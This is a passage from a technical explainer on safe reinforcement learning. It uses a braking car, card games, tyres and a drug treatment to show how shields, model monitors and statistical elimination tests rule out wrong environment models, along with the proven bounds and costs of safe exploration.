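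Before the train runs, the designers have to prove several statements about this rule, including that it permits at least one action in every state the agent can reach by following it. The proof also yields a fallback action, which for the train is full braking. A program called a *shield* checks each action the learning algorithm proposes and replaces any action the rule does not permit with the fallback. The designers also have to prove that tighter bounds never turn a safe state into an unsafe one. This follows automatically for a finite list of candidates but could fail for a hand-written rule.

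If a rule let the car enter the lane at the fork while both models were still possible, the proof that an action is always available would fail. That failure would alert the designers to the trap before the car entered it.

Feng and colleagues compared three agents in simulation: one without a shield, one whose shield learns from observations, and one whose shield keeps its initial bounds. The agents trained for 80,000 steps on the first task below and for 400,000 on each of the others. Neither shielded agent crashed in any task, during training or afterwards.

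| Task | Crashes in training without a shield | Reward without a shield | Reward with a learning shield | Reward with a fixed shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 111 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Train on irregular tracks, accurate sensors | 103 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Train on regular tracks, noisy sensors | 94 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 326 | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 |
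| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 987 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

The crash counts are averages over repeated runs, and the rewards come from tests after training. The simulated environments satisfied the shield's assumptions, so the absence of crashes was expected. The rewards show how much of the reward lost to caution an agent can recover by learning. In the aircraft task, the learning shield recovered nearly all of that loss, while the agent without a shield still crashed an average of 25 times after training. In the bridge task, the fixed shield failed completely because the robot has to find out where the bridge is before it can cross the river safely.

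## Deciding when an observation rules a model out

The elimination loop removes a candidate as soon as its transition monitor returns "no". That works for a car with an exact speedometer and brakes that always behave the same way. Real speedometers are slightly wrong and wheels sometimes slip, so the software needs a rule for how large a mismatch must be before it removes a candidate. A lenient rule keeps false candidates and makes the car more cautious than necessary, while a strict one may remove the true model, which the safety proof depends on keeping.

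### Exact measurements

In a deterministic environment, one wrong prediction rules out a candidate model. The candidate assigned probability 1 to a single next state, so it assigned probability 0 to what happened, and no number of correct predictions can make up for that. A correct prediction is much weaker evidence, since several candidates may have made the same one. Repeating the same test from the same state adds no information, because every surviving candidate has already predicted that result correctly.

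Fulton and Platzer's monitors also handle candidates that don't give an exact value for every quantity. For example, a candidate might specify only that the braking strength lies between 3 and 5 and may vary from one second to the next. It predicts a range of speeds, and its monitor returns "no" only for a speed outside that range. Even if 1,000 tests in a row showed a strength of exactly 3, the candidate would not be ruled out, because it assigns no probabilities to the values in its range.

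### Measurements with a known error limit

Suppose the speedometer can be wrong by up to 1.5 metres per second in either direction. The software then keeps every candidate whose prediction is within 1.5 metres per second of the reading. The table shows which readings fit each braking strength if the car starts at exactly 20 metres per second.

| Braking strength | Speed after 1 s | Readings that fit | Speed after 2 s | Readings that fit |
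|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 16.5 to 19.5 | 16 | 14.5 to 17.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 14.5 to 17.5 | 12 | 10.5 to 13.5 |
| 8 | 12 | 10.5 to 13.5 | 4 | 2.5 to 5.5 |

A reading of 17 metres per second after one second of braking rules out a braking strength of 8 but fits both 2 and 4, so the car still has to allow 100 metres for stopping. A test is certain to separate two candidates if their predictions differ by more than twice the error limit, and here twice the limit is 3 metres per second. The predictions for 2 and 4 differ by 2 metres per second after one second and by 4 after two. After two seconds, the ranges of possible readings therefore no longer overlap, and any reading fits at most one strength.

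In practice the car also has to measure its starting speed. Mitsch and Platzer (2018) derive monitors for this situation in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*. Their monitor accepts two successive readings if some possible true value near the first could lead, under the model, to some possible true value near the second. The errors in the two readings can add up, so the monitor has to tolerate a mismatch of up to 3 metres per second. To be sure of distinguishing a braking rate of 2 metres per second squared from one of 4, the car now needs predicted speeds more than 6 metres per second apart, which takes over three seconds of braking.

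A monitor that compares only neighbouring readings can miss a steady drift. Suppose the true strength is 4 and the speedometer, read once a second, shows 20, 16, 12 and 8. The candidate with a strength of 2 predicts a drop of 2 each second, but the readings drop by 4. Each mismatch of 2 is within the tolerance of 3, so the monitor never rules the candidate out, even though the candidate's total error keeps growing.

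Mitsch and Platzer solve this by carrying forward the range of true values that could explain all the readings so far. For the candidate with a strength of 2, the calculation goes like this:

- The first reading, 20, allows a true speed between 18.5 and 21.5.
- After one second the candidate predicts 16.5 to 19.5, and the reading of 16 allows 14.5 to 17.5. Only 16.5 to 17.5 satisfies both.
- After another second the candidate predicts 14.5 to 15.5, and the reading of 12 allows 10.5 to 13.5. No speed satisfies both, so the software removes the candidate.

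The software only has to store the two ends of the range. Because sensor errors vary, the range usually narrows as readings accumulate.

When speed is measured with error, a transition monitor keeps a candidate if it fits *some* possible true speed, but an action monitor may permit an action only if it is safe at *every* possible true speed. If the speed reading is 20, the car could be travelling at 21.5, so under the candidate with the weakest brakes it could need 116 metres to stop instead of 100.

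All of this assumes that the sensor's error never exceeds its limit. Mitsch and Platzer state this assumption and leave it to other software to catch faulty readings, for example by comparing several sensors. Many sensors have no strict limit. If the speedometer's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres per second, about one reading in 370 is off by more than the limit of 1.5. Over 1,000 readings, the chance of at least one such error is 93 percent, and a single one can remove the true model. Doubling the limit to 3 would make this extremely unlikely, but the car would then need to brake for more than three seconds to separate 2 from 4, even with a known starting speed.

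### Impossible and unlikely transitions

When outcomes are random, a candidate can give a low probability to what happened and still be true. The software therefore has to distinguish transitions that are impossible under a candidate from those that are merely unlikely. Chatterjee and colleagues illustrate the difference with two card games.

In the missing-card game, every draw is a revealing transition, because the card that turns up can't be the missing one. The player can keep drawing and reshuffling until only one candidate is left, and then guess without risk of error.

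The duplicate-card game uses 53 cards, a full deck plus a second copy of one card, and the player has to name the duplicate. Any card can turn up whichever one is duplicated, so no single draw rules out a candidate. The duplicate is twice as likely to turn up as any other card, so a player who draws long enough and names the most frequent card will almost certainly be right. Another card could still be ahead by chance when the player stops, and more draws make this less likely but never impossible.

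Some pairs of candidates combine both cases. Suppose a worn brake cable triggers a warning light in one test out of ten, and a sound cable never does. A single light proves that the cable is worn, but fifty tests without a light don't prove that it is sound, since a worn cable would produce the same result in about one out of every 200 sets of fifty tests.

This matters for safety because the strict procedure removes only candidates that an observation makes impossible. If the duplicate-card game forbids wrong guesses, a player who follows that procedure can never guess. Statistical elimination would eventually permit a guess, with a small probability of error. Chatterjee and colleagues call a state *limit-sure winning* if, for any error probability above zero, some policy fails with at most that probability under every candidate. They prove that recognising such states is PSPACE-complete,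 as is recognising states where some policy succeeds with probability 1 under every candidate.

### The Parameter Elimination algorithm

Dyagilev, Mannor and Shimkin, in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Parameterized Models*, handle impossible and unlikely transitions with one score. Their Parameter Elimination algorithm starts with N candidates and a permitted error probability δ. Each candidate m has a running total, its cumulative log-likelihood:

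Gₜ(m) = ln pₘ(s₁ | s₀, a₀) + ln pₘ(s₂ | s₁, a₁) + … + ln pₘ(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

This is the logarithm of the probability that the candidate gives to everything observed so far, given the actions. (If rewards are random too, the algorithm adds their log-probabilities.) After each transition, the algorithm does three things:

1. It updates the total of every surviving candidate.
2. It removes each candidate whose total is minus infinity, which means that the candidate gave probability 0 to something that happened.
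3. It finds the highest total and removes each candidate that trails it by more than ln(3(N − 1)/δ).

The comparison in step 3 is a *sequential probability ratio test*, a method developed by the statistician Abraham Wald. The test continues until the evidence favors one hypothesis strongly enough, so the number of observations isn't fixed in advance.

This version of the driving example adds chance and leaves out the bridge. It is unknown whether the car's tyres are new or worn. New tyres slip for an instant in 10 percent of one-second braking tests, and worn tyres in 30 percent. The wheel sensors register every slip, and a slip is too short to affect the speed. Worn tyres may burst above 25 metres per second, so the car must stay below that speed until every candidate with worn tyres has been ruled out. Three braking strengths and two tyre conditions again make six candidates. In the true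 model, the braking strength is 4 and the tyres are new.

With an exact speedometer, the first test removes the four candidates with a strength of 2 or 8, because they gave probability 0 to the reading. Only the tyres remain in question. With N = 6 and δ = 0.05, the threshold is ln(3 × 5/0.05) = ln 300, or about 5.70. Each test changes the lead of new tyres over worn ones as follows:

| Result of the test | Probability with new tyres | Probability with worn tyres | Change in the lead |
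|---|---|---|---|
| No slip | 0.9 | 0.7 | +0.251 |
| Slip | 0.1 | 0.3 | −1.099 |

If the tyres are new, the lead grows by an average of 0.9 × 0.251 − 0.1 × 1.099 = 0.116 nats per test (a *nat* is the unit of information used with natural logarithms). Reaching 5.70 nats takes about 49 tests. It would take 23 tests without a slip, but each slip cancels the gain from between four and five tests without one. If the tyres were worn, the lead would move the other way by an average of 0.154 nats per test, and the algorithm would remove the candidate with new tyres after about 37 tests.

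In the duplicate-card game there are 52 candidates, and the threshold for the same δ is 8.03. Each appearance of a card adds ln 2, or 0.69, to its total relative to the others, so the algorithm removes a card once another has appeared at least 12 more times. The duplicate takes 636 draws on average to build that lead over any one other card. In the missing-card game, about 230 draws rule out every wrong candidate with certainty.

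A simpler method, which Chatterjee and colleagues use in a proof, is to repeat an action a fixed number of times and pick the candidate whose probability is closest to the observed frequency. If the candidates' probabilities differ by η and the permitted probability of error is ε, then 2 ln(2/ε)/η² repetitions are enough. (The published proof has 1/ε instead of 2/ε, which overlooks that the observed frequency can be either too high or too low.) For slip probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3 and an error probability of 1 in 300, the formula gives 320 tests. This is much higher than 49 because a number fixed in advance must be large enough to allow for unlucky runs, and because the formula relies on an inequality that holds for any pair of probabilities. The sequential test stops as soon as the evidence is sufficient.

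### Why the errors add up to at most δ/3

The algorithm can remove the true model only if some false candidate makes the observations more than 3(N − 1)/δ times as probable as the true model does. In the tyre example that factor is 300.

For any one false candidate, consider­ing only the histories that end when its lead over the true model first passes a factor of 300, no two can both happen, so their probabilities under that candidate add up to at most 1. Each history is less than 1/300 as probable under the true model, so the true probability that one of them happens is at most 1/300. With six candidates, five are false, and each could eliminate the true model with at most this probability, so the total probability of eliminating it is at most 5/300, or 1/60. For N candidates, the bound is (N − 1) × δ/(3(N − 1)) = δ/3.

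This argument covers the entire run, so the software can check the totals after every transition without increasing the risk. It also holds for any policy, because a policy chooses actions using only what the agent has observed. Given the same observations, the action probabilities are the same under every candidate, so they cancel in the comparison. Dyagilev and colleagues' elimination test therefore works just as well for an agent that takes only safe actions, although their own agent is optimistic, like Sunehag and Hutter's, and therefore not safe.

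The true risk is often below δ/3. In the tyre example, the first speed reading removes four of the five false candidates, and a removed candidate can't eliminate any others. Only one false candidate remains, so the risk is at most 1 in 300.

Dyagilev and colleagues use the other two thirds of δ for a guarantee about speed. One third covers the possibility that the agent acts badly for a long time without collecting useful evidence, and one third covers the possibility that plenty of evidence fails to trigger an elimination. Engineers who care only about keeping the true model can drop the factor of 3 and use a threshold of ln((N − 1)/δ). With δ = 0.05, the threshold is 4.61, which takes about 40 tests to reach.

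### The proven bound on mistakes

Dyagilev and colleagues also prove a limit on how many mistakes their agent makes. A mistake here is a step at which the agent's policy has a value more than ε below the best possible. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of mistakes is at most proportional to

N × R³ / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶)

apart from logarithmic factors, where R is the largest average reward per step and γ is the discount factor. The number of states and actions doesn't appear, so the bound is the same for a small problem and an enormous one with equally many candidates.

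The constants are very large. With N = 6, δ = 0.05, R = 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1 (a tenth of the highest possible value), the more precise version of the bound permits about 81 billion mistakes, whereas the tyre question took 49 tests.

The two numbers measure different things, but most of the gap arises because the proof multiplies 55 million informative steps by about 1,500 mistakes per informative step.

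A step is informative if the true model and the candidate the agent is following differ enough to affect the value noticeably. With these parameters, the differences in their outcome probabilities need to add up to just over 0.0025. For the slip test, the total is 0.4. Information grows roughly with the square of the difference, so by the measure used in the proof, a slip test provides about 43,000 times as much information as the weakest informative step. The proof has to assume that every informative step is this weak. It also assumes that each step provides evidence against only one of the five false candidates. With the slip test's actual information, the same reasoning would require about 255 tests to rule out one false candidate. That is still five times the average of 49, because the proof has to allow for bad luck and uses inequalities that are not tight.

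The factor of 1,500 accounts for waiting, because after a mistake the proof guarantees only a 5 percent chance that the agent will take an informative step or remove a candidate within the next 37 steps. The car doesn't have to wait, since it can test its brakes at any time.

Simulations confirm that the bound is far above the number of mistakes the algorithm typically makes. *Reinforcement Learning with Polynomial Learning Rate in Parameterized Models*, a later paper by Dyagilev, Mannor and Shimkin, simulates a queue of up to 50 jobs with one unknown arrival rate and two unknown service rates. Each rate had nine possible values, giving 729 candidate models. In runs of ten million steps, the algorithm took roughly 100 to 200 wrong actions. A method that learned without a list of candidates took about 10,600, even in its best 700 of 1,000 runs. The algorithm also removed the true model much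 less often than δ/3 would allow. The paper describes its bounds as loose and useful mainly for showing how the number of mistakes depends on each parameter.

The dependence on N, at least, is unavoidable without further assumptions. Suppose one of N slot machines pays out more often than the rest, and a different machine is the good one in each candidate model. Any learner may have to try all of them, so the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to N.

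### Comparing returns

In some environments, what happens next depends on everything that has happened before. For example, each past use of a car's brakes may make them fade by an amount that depends on how hard and how recently the car braked. The agent is then never in the same situation twice, so it can't estimate the probability of a transition by counting how often it occurs. *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) therefore compares the reward that each model predicts with the reward the agent receives.

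Their algorithm works in phases. It looks for the two surviving models that disagree most about the value of some policy over a limited number of steps. If they disagree by more than ε/4, the agent follows that policy for the whole phase and adds up the discounted rewards, a total known as the *return*. The algorithm then records two numbers:

- For the model with the higher prediction: (1 − γ) × (predicted return − received return)
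- For the model with the lower prediction: (1 − γ) × (received return − predicted return)

If a model is true, its number averages zero, because good and bad luck cancel out. As long as the true model survives, its own prediction lies between the two extremes, so neither number can have a negative average and at least one must have a positive one. The algorithm adds up each model's numbers and removes the model if the sum over E phases reaches

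√(2E ln(E/δ₁))

where δ₁ is a small fraction of δ. Luck alone makes the sum grow roughly in proportion to √E, while a persistent error makes it grow in proportion to E, so a wrong prediction eventually crosses the line. The algorithm keeps separate sums for large and small disagreements and checks them only at certain values of E. With these precautions, the true model survives for ever with probability at least 1 − δ/4.

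Suppose N = 6, δ = 0.05, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, and a model keeps predicting a return of 8 when the agent receives 5 on average. Each phase then adds about 0.3 to the model's sum, and removing the model takes around 375 phases of 44 steps each. This is slow because the test reduces 44 steps to one number and must allow for the widest possible variation in returns.

Dyagilev and colleagues' likelihood test would also work here, provided that each candidate gives a probability to every next observation. It scores the history as a whole, so no state needs to recur. The return test has the advantage of ignoring differences that don't affect reward. Two models that disagree only about the colour of passing cars can both stay on the list without harm. For the same reason, the return test can distinguish a harmless outcome from a dangerous one only if their rewards differ.

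Lattimore and colleagues prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, the number of steps at which their agent is more than ε below the best value grows in proportion to N/(ε²(1 − γ)³), and that there is a set of environments in which no algorithm can do better. This bound grows more slowly than Dyagilev and colleagues' bound, but its constants are larger. For the parameters above, it gives about 7 trillion steps, compared with 81 billion. With γ = 0.99, the return test has the smaller bound.

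Neither bound is evidence of safe exploration, because an agent stuck in a trap makes no further mistakes by this measure. Lattimore and colleagues point out that an algorithm could minimise its count of mistakes by heading straight for a trap, and they consider this a fault of the criterion.

### Removing the true model by mistake

Fulton and Platzer's safety proof relies on the true model's monitor accepting every transition that really occurs. A statistical test can eliminate the true model by chance, when the observations happen to fit a false model better. After that, an action only has to pass the monitors of false models, and the safety theorem no longer applies.

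Wrongly removing a candidate is only sometimes dangerous. Suppose the speedometer's error is assumed to be at most 1.5, but one reading is off by 1.8. If the true braking strength is 4 and the reading after one second is 17.8 instead of 16, only the candidate with a strength of 2 survives, and the car starts braking earlier than it needs to. If the true strength is 2 and the reading is 16.2 instead of 18, only the candidate with a strength of 4 survives. The car then starts braking 50 metres before the turn-off when it needs 100, and it enters the bridge. Longer braking would expose the mistake, but the car may not brake for that long until it tries to stop at the turn-off.

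Dyagilev and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm can't undo such an error, so the probability of making one must be small. With their threshold, the agent avoids forbidden states with probability at least 1 − δ/3 rather than with certainty, provided the theorem's other assumptions hold. This probability covers the whole run, so the risk doesn't build up from step to step. For δ = 0.05 and six candidates, the risk of eliminating the true model is at most 1 in 60. That might be acceptable in a simulation, but in a fleet of 60,000 cars it would allow 1,000 to eliminate the true model.

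The threshold depends on the logarithm of the risk, so a much smaller risk requires relatively few extra tests. To limit the risk to one in a million, the software needs a threshold of ln(5 × 1,000,000), or about 15.4. The tyre question then takes about 133 tests instead of 49, which is less than three times as many for a risk nearly 17,000 times smaller.

The software runs this risk again each time it restores all the candidates, as Fulton and Platzer's cruise control had to do in every episode. Over 1,000 episodes, a risk of 1 in 60 per episode would allow nearly 17 wrong removals on average. Dividing δ by 1,000 keeps the total risk at its original level. In the tyre example, this adds 6.9 to the threshold and about 59 tests to each episode.

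## Choosing safe experiments that tell models apart

A transition can rule out a model only if the model predicted something else. If the car only held its speed on an empty road, all six candidates would remain after an hour, and the car would be as cautious as when it started.

An action is *distinguishing* if its result can rule out at least one surviving candidate. In the basic loop, the agent takes such an action only if the learning algorithm happens to pick it for its reward, or if nothing else is permitted. Fulton and Platzer also give an active version, which looks for distinguishing actions and makes the agent take them.

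### Forcing a test at a set rate

The active version needs one more function from each candidate, which predicts the next state from the current state, an action and a length of time. The designers also set an *elimination rate* between 0 and 1. In each round, the action monitors first determine which actions are safe under every surviving model. The program then does two things:

1. It predicts the result of each safe action under each surviving model, and marks the actions for which at least two predictions differ.
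2. With a probability equal to the elimination rate, it makes the agent choose among the marked actions, if there are any. Otherwise the learning algorithm may choose any safe action.

Two different exact predictions can't both come true, so taking a marked action always eliminates at least one model. For the moving car, braking is the marked action. With an elimination rate of 0.1, the program forces a braking test in about one round out of ten until the brakes' strength is known. After that, no safe action can tell the two remaining models apart, and the agent can pursue reward in every round.

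Each forced test replaces an action that the learning algorithm might have chosen for its reward. Testing more often therefore lowers reward at the start, but it lifts unnecessary restrictions sooner.

### When the list shrinks to the true model

Fulton and Platzer prove that, with probability 1, the active version eventually eliminates every model except the true one. The theorem makes the strong assumption that in every state, for each wrong model, there is an action that is safe under all the surviving models and whose result would contradict that wrong model.

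The proof counts successful rounds. As long as a wrong model remains, each round removes at least one with probability q or more. If the list starts with k wrong models, k successes are enough to remove them all. The probability that any wrong model is left after n rounds is therefore at most the probability of fewer than k successes:

C(n,0)(1 − q)ⁿ + C(n,1) q(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹ + … + C(n,k−1) qᵏ⁻¹(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹

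Here C(n,j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n rounds succeed. With three wrong models and q = 0.1, the bound after 100 rounds is 0.00003 + 0.00030 + 0.00162, or about 0.002. Removing all three takes at most 30 rounds on average.

The published proof leaves out the binomial coefficients C(n,j), so its formula gives 0.00003 for the same case, about 1/65 of the correct value. The corrected sum still goes to zero as n grows, so the theorem holds, but anyone who used the printed formula to decide how long to test would stop far too early.

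The car doesn't meet the theorem's condition. The model with an icy bridge has no safe distinguishing action, and even the braking strengths can't be told apart when the car is stationary, because braking then reveals nothing. The second failure is harmless if the car keeps returning to speeds at which it can test its brakes. Each visit gives it another chance of at least q, so the wrong strengths are still eliminated with probability 1. Random outcomes also weaken the guarantee, because a model must then fall below an elimination threshold, and one test may not eliminate any models.

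### Wasting the only good test

Without the condition, a test that looks sensible can make a better one impossible. Fulton and Platzer give a counterexample with a single quantity x, which must never be negative. The agent can set x to 0 or 1 at time zero and can't change it again. In the three possible models, x stays constant (x′ = 0), grows steadily (x′ = 5), or grows in proportion to its size (x′ = x).

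| Model | x after 1 second, starting from 0 | x after 1 second, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x′ = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x′ = 5 | 5 | 6 |
| x′ = x | 0 | 2.72 |

Both choices are safe and distinguishing. Starting from 1 identifies the true model, whichever it is. Starting from 0 only shows whether x′ = 5 is true. If it is false, x remains at 0 under both of the other models, so no later observation can separate them.

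The active algorithm allows either choice because it requires only that the next test eliminate at least one model. In this example the mistake has no consequences, since the two remaining models make the same predictions about everything that will happen. The mistake would matter if a gust of wind could later push x above 0, because x would then grow without limit under one model and stay constant under the other.

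Counting the groups of models that each test would separate fixes this example, because starting from 0 gives two groups and starting from 1 gives three. Looking one step ahead is still not enough in general, because a test that splits the list less evenly can be better if it leaves the agent where it can keep testing. To find the best sequence, the agent has to plan over pairs of a state and a set of surviving models, as it does for safety. Fulton and Platzer present the one-step rule as a heuristic and report that it worked well in their simulations.

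### How many tests it takes

If every test removes at least a share ρ of the surviving models, a list of N models has at most (1 − ρ)ᵀN left after T tests. Only one model remains once T reaches

ln N / −ln(1 − ρ)

rounded up. The number of tests therefore grows with the logarithm of the length of the list, and squaring the number of models only doubles it.

| Removed by each test | Tests for 64 models | Tests for 4,096 models |
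|---|---|---|
| One half | 6 | 12 |
| One quarter | 15 | 29 |
| One tenth | 40 | 79 |
| A single model | 63 | 4,095 |

A test with many possible results can eliminate more than half of the remaining models. With an exact speedometer, a single second of braking reduces 13 possible brake strengths to one. Safe exploration can only use tests that are safe under every remaining model, which rules out an experiment that would split the list in half by causing a crash under half the models.

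*Adversarial Causal Intervention Falsification* (Eslami, 2026) applies this argument to causal models, which predict what happens to other variables when an experimenter sets one. The simulation has four variables in a row. Each of the three links between them can run in either direction, which gives eight possible models. Setting one of the middle variables identifies the true model immediately in half of the cases and narrows the candidates to two in the rest. Choosing experiments by how much the models disagreed identified the true model in 1.50 experiments on average, compared with 2.24 for random choice.

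Eslami's theorem states the logarithmic bound for a rule that runs the experiment on which two surviving models disagree most, but this rule doesn't guarantee the bound. Suppose there is always an experiment that splits the surviving models about evenly into two groups, with predictions 1 metre per second apart. Suppose each model also has an experiment on which its prediction is 10 metres per second away from all the others. The rule always picks an experiment of the second kind, which may rule out only one model, so it may need 63 experiments for 64 models. To get the bound, the agent should instead pick the experiment for which the largest group of agreeing models is as small as possible.

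### The least that elimination can cost

With some lists, as in the slot-machine example, no test splits the models well, and the number of steps needed for learning grows in proportion to N. Lattimore and colleagues point out that their general bound, which grows in the same way, is very pessimistic for ordinary environments with finitely many states. A list that approximates every possible set of transition probabilities grows exponentially with the number of states. The steps needed for learning grow at most with the square of the number of states, because the agent's observations in one state rule out a large part of the list at once.

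Random costs add a further limit. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, study agents that have to find out which actions are unsafe. An action is unsafe if its average cost exceeds a threshold, or if it can lead to a state where every action is unsafe. They define the difficulty of recognising an unsafe action as follows:

- If its average cost exceeds the threshold by a gap g, the difficulty is 1/g².
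- If the danger lies in a later state, the difficulty is that state's own difficulty divided by the probability of reaching it. If there are several such states, the easiest one counts.

A gap of 0.1 gives a difficulty of 100. If the agent reaches a state of that difficulty only once in a hundred attempts, the action leading there has a difficulty of 10,000. Zuo and colleagues construct environments in which any method that errs with probability at most δ must, on average, take the unsafe action a number of times at least proportional to its difficulty times ln(1/δ). For unrelated actions, these minimums add up. Identifying the safe actions can reduce the agent's reward even when the rewards of safe behaviour are deterministic.

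Their agents may break the safety limit while learning. An agent that must never break it can't collect this evidence by taking the unsafe action, so it needs models that connect dangerous actions with harmless ones. If the car's brakes had a strength of 2, one second of early braking would show that braking 50 metres before the turn-off is too late, without the car having to try it. The approach road and the bridge's surface are not connected in this way.

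### Exploring where models disagree

Much of the work on exploration studies how to find informative experiments in large environments without considering safety. Henaff (2019), in *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces*, describes an algorithm called DREEM that keeps a list of models and explores where they disagree. In each round, it simulates every available policy under each surviving model and picks the policy for which two of the models predict the most different states. It then runs that policy repeatedly in the real environment and removes the models whose predictions were too far off.

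The method works because two models that make different predictions can't both match the environment, so data from the chosen policy will expose an error in at least one of them. If no policy produces enough disagreement, all the models are close enough to the truth along every available path, so the algorithm stops exploring and plans with any one of them.

Henaff proves that DREEM finds a nearly optimal policy if the true model is on the list and the planning is exact. The number of rounds depends on the length of a run and on a measure of the environment's complexity, which is never more than the number of states, but not on the number of models. A longer list requires more data only because the algorithm has to measure every model's error reliably, and the data needed for this grow with the logarithm of N. Computation scales less well with the list's length, since DREEM has to go through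 all the surviving models both to plan and to eliminate. Henaff's practical version replaces the list with an *ensemble*, a small group of neural networks trained on the same data.

More recent methods use the same idea, but usually without an explicit list of models. *Learning Soft Robotic Dynamics with Active Exploration* (2025) rewards a robot for visiting states where its learned model is still uncertain. An ensemble can estimate this uncertainty from how much its members' predictions differ. One variant plans with the model's average prediction. Another optimises expected performance over sampled models, and can miss informative regions that the robot would reach under only a few of them. Agreement within an ensemble is weaker evidence than agreement among the models remaining from a complete list, because all the networks may be wrong in the same way.

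Choosing experiments by disagreement alone is dangerous. Once the car knows how strong its brakes are, its two remaining models disagree only about what happens on the bridge, so a car using DREEM would drive onto it. A car using Lattimore and colleagues' algorithm would too, because the models also disagree about the reward there.

### What the optimistic agent risks

Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent follows the surviving model that predicts the highest reward until an observation contradicts it, rather than looking for experiments where the models disagree. As long as no observation contradicts the model, the agent receives exactly the reward the model predicted. The true model is among the survivors, and none of them predicts a higher reward, so the agent is doing as well as possible. If the prediction is wrong in a way that affects the agent's reward, an observation will eventually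 eliminate the model.

This gives a simple limit on mistakes, which are again steps where the policy's value is more than ε below the best possible. In a deterministic environment with rewards between 0 and 1, mistakes can occur only shortly before a contradiction, since a contradiction in the distant future has little effect on discounted reward. Each contradiction also removes at least one model. The number of mistakes is therefore at most

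N × ln(1/(ε(1 − γ))) / (1 − γ)

For six models, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the limit is 138 steps. Dyagilev and colleagues' bound for random outcomes is about 81 billion steps with the same values.

To apply the bound to the car at the turn-off, let each step last a minute, and let the reward at each step be 1 after arrival and 0 on the road or in a wreck. Crossing a firm bridge takes 2 minutes and has a value of 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. The detour takes 10 minutes and has a value of about 3.5. The agent compares 8.1 under the firm models with 3.5 under the icy ones, so it drives onto the bridge. If the bridge is icy, this fatal choice counts as only one of the 138 permitted mistakes, because every policy has a value of 0 after the crash.

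Optimism about the brakes causes the same trouble. Suppose a sign warns that the bridge is icy, so only the braking strength is unknown. To save time, an optimistic agent assumes a strength of 8 and holds its speed until 25 metres before the turn-off. After one second of braking, the speedometer shows 16 instead of 12, and the agent drops the wrong model. By then it needs 32 metres to stop but has only 7 left.

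An agent can still use optimism to choose where to explore if a separate constraint keeps it safe on the way. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025), the agent uses one plausible, optimistic model to plan a visit to an informative state, but the policy it carries out must be safe under every plausible model and return to a known safe set. If the optimistic model is wrong, the agent ends up somewhere other than the state it planned to visit. It loses time but stays safe, and it learns from the difference between the predicted and actual outcomes.

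### Evidence that arrives too late

The late-braking car got the evidence it needed only from the action that made stopping impossible. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) calls an action a *commitment* if, after taking it, the agent no longer has a safe way to continue under some model that is still possible. The agent can justify a commitment only with evidence it collected beforehand.

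In some systems, the agent can gather only a limited total amount of such evidence, however long it waits. In Saligrama's example, a machine can tolerate a total heat load of d₀. A command of strength u earns a reward of u and uses up θu² of this tolerance. The machine is either healthy (θ = 0) or worn, with a known positive θ. After each command, a sensor shows θu plus random noise with standard deviation σ.

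On a healthy machine, a command provides on average (θu)²/(2σ²) nats of evidence against the worn model. Until the agent has ruled that model out, the sum of all the u² must stay within d₀/θ. The total evidence is therefore at most

θd₀/(2σ²)

Many gentle commands together provide no more information than one strong command. With θ = 1, d₀ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the total information is at most 2 nats. If the agent may overheat a worn machine with a probability of at most one in a million, Saligrama's inequality implies that it can exceed the worn machine's limits in at most about 18 percent of runs on a healthy machine. In the remaining runs, at least about 82 percent, it must treat the healthy machine as worn forever, so its loss compared with an operator who knows the machine's condition grows in proportion to time.

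Brakes are a much easier case. Saligrama shows that maximum braking is both safe and informative, and a vehicle can repeat the test without using up its safety margin. A controller that tests this way has a total loss of at most order √(T ln T) over T steps, so its average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

Myers (2026), in *Restorative Control and the Limits of Safe Model Discrimination*, studies a case where two candidate models predict nearly the same measurements until the harm is done. The example is a simplified medical treatment in which a drug must push the patient past a threshold, after which recovery continues without it. The drug can act by two routes. Under one model the first route damages one organ, and under the other the second route damages a different organ. Each organ can tolerate limited damage, which has little effect on the measurements until the organ fails.

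Suppose recovery takes at least 12 units of exposure and each organ tolerates less than 5. A fixed plan that is safe under both models must send less than 5 units along each route, which is less than 10 in total, so it cannot reach 12. If each organ instead tolerated up to 8 units, the doctor could send 7 along each route, for a total of 14. That plan would be safe under both models, so the doctor would not need to find out which was true.

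Adjusting the treatment to the measurements helps only if the models' predictions differ enough. Let D be the largest difference between their predicted outputs, σ the measurement noise and N the number of measurements. When the required exposure exceeds the two tolerances combined, Myers proves that

(chance of no safe recovery under one model) + (chance of organ failure under the other) ≥ 1 − D√N/(2σ)

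With D = 0.01, σ = 0.5 and 100 measurements, the right-hand side is 0.9, so a treatment that causes organ failure in at most 1 percent of cases under one model can succeed in at most 11 percent of cases under the other. More measurements loosen this limit, but only with the square root of their number.

### Designing an input that separates the models

Engineers can sometimes work out in advance a sequence of actions that is certain to identify the model. *Optimal Input Design for Affine Model Discrimination with Applications in Intention-Aware Vehicles* (2017) calls this a *separating input*. For any starting state and noise within stated limits, the resulting observations must fit only one of the models. The input must also keep the system's states within limits, and the designer looks for the input that meets these requirements while minimizing a chosen objective function.

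For the car, suppose the starting speed is exactly 20 metres per second and later readings can be wrong by up to 1.5. The predictions for braking strengths of 2 and 4 must then differ by more than 3 metres per second, so the shortest braking test that is certain to tell them apart lasts slightly longer than 1.5 seconds. The test is safe if the car starts braking at least 100 metres before the turn-off.

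The 2017 paper distinguishes two versions of the problem. In the exact version, the moment when two models' outputs differ may depend on the noise. The conservative version requires the outputs to differ at the same moment whatever the noise, so it can reject an input that would have separated the models.

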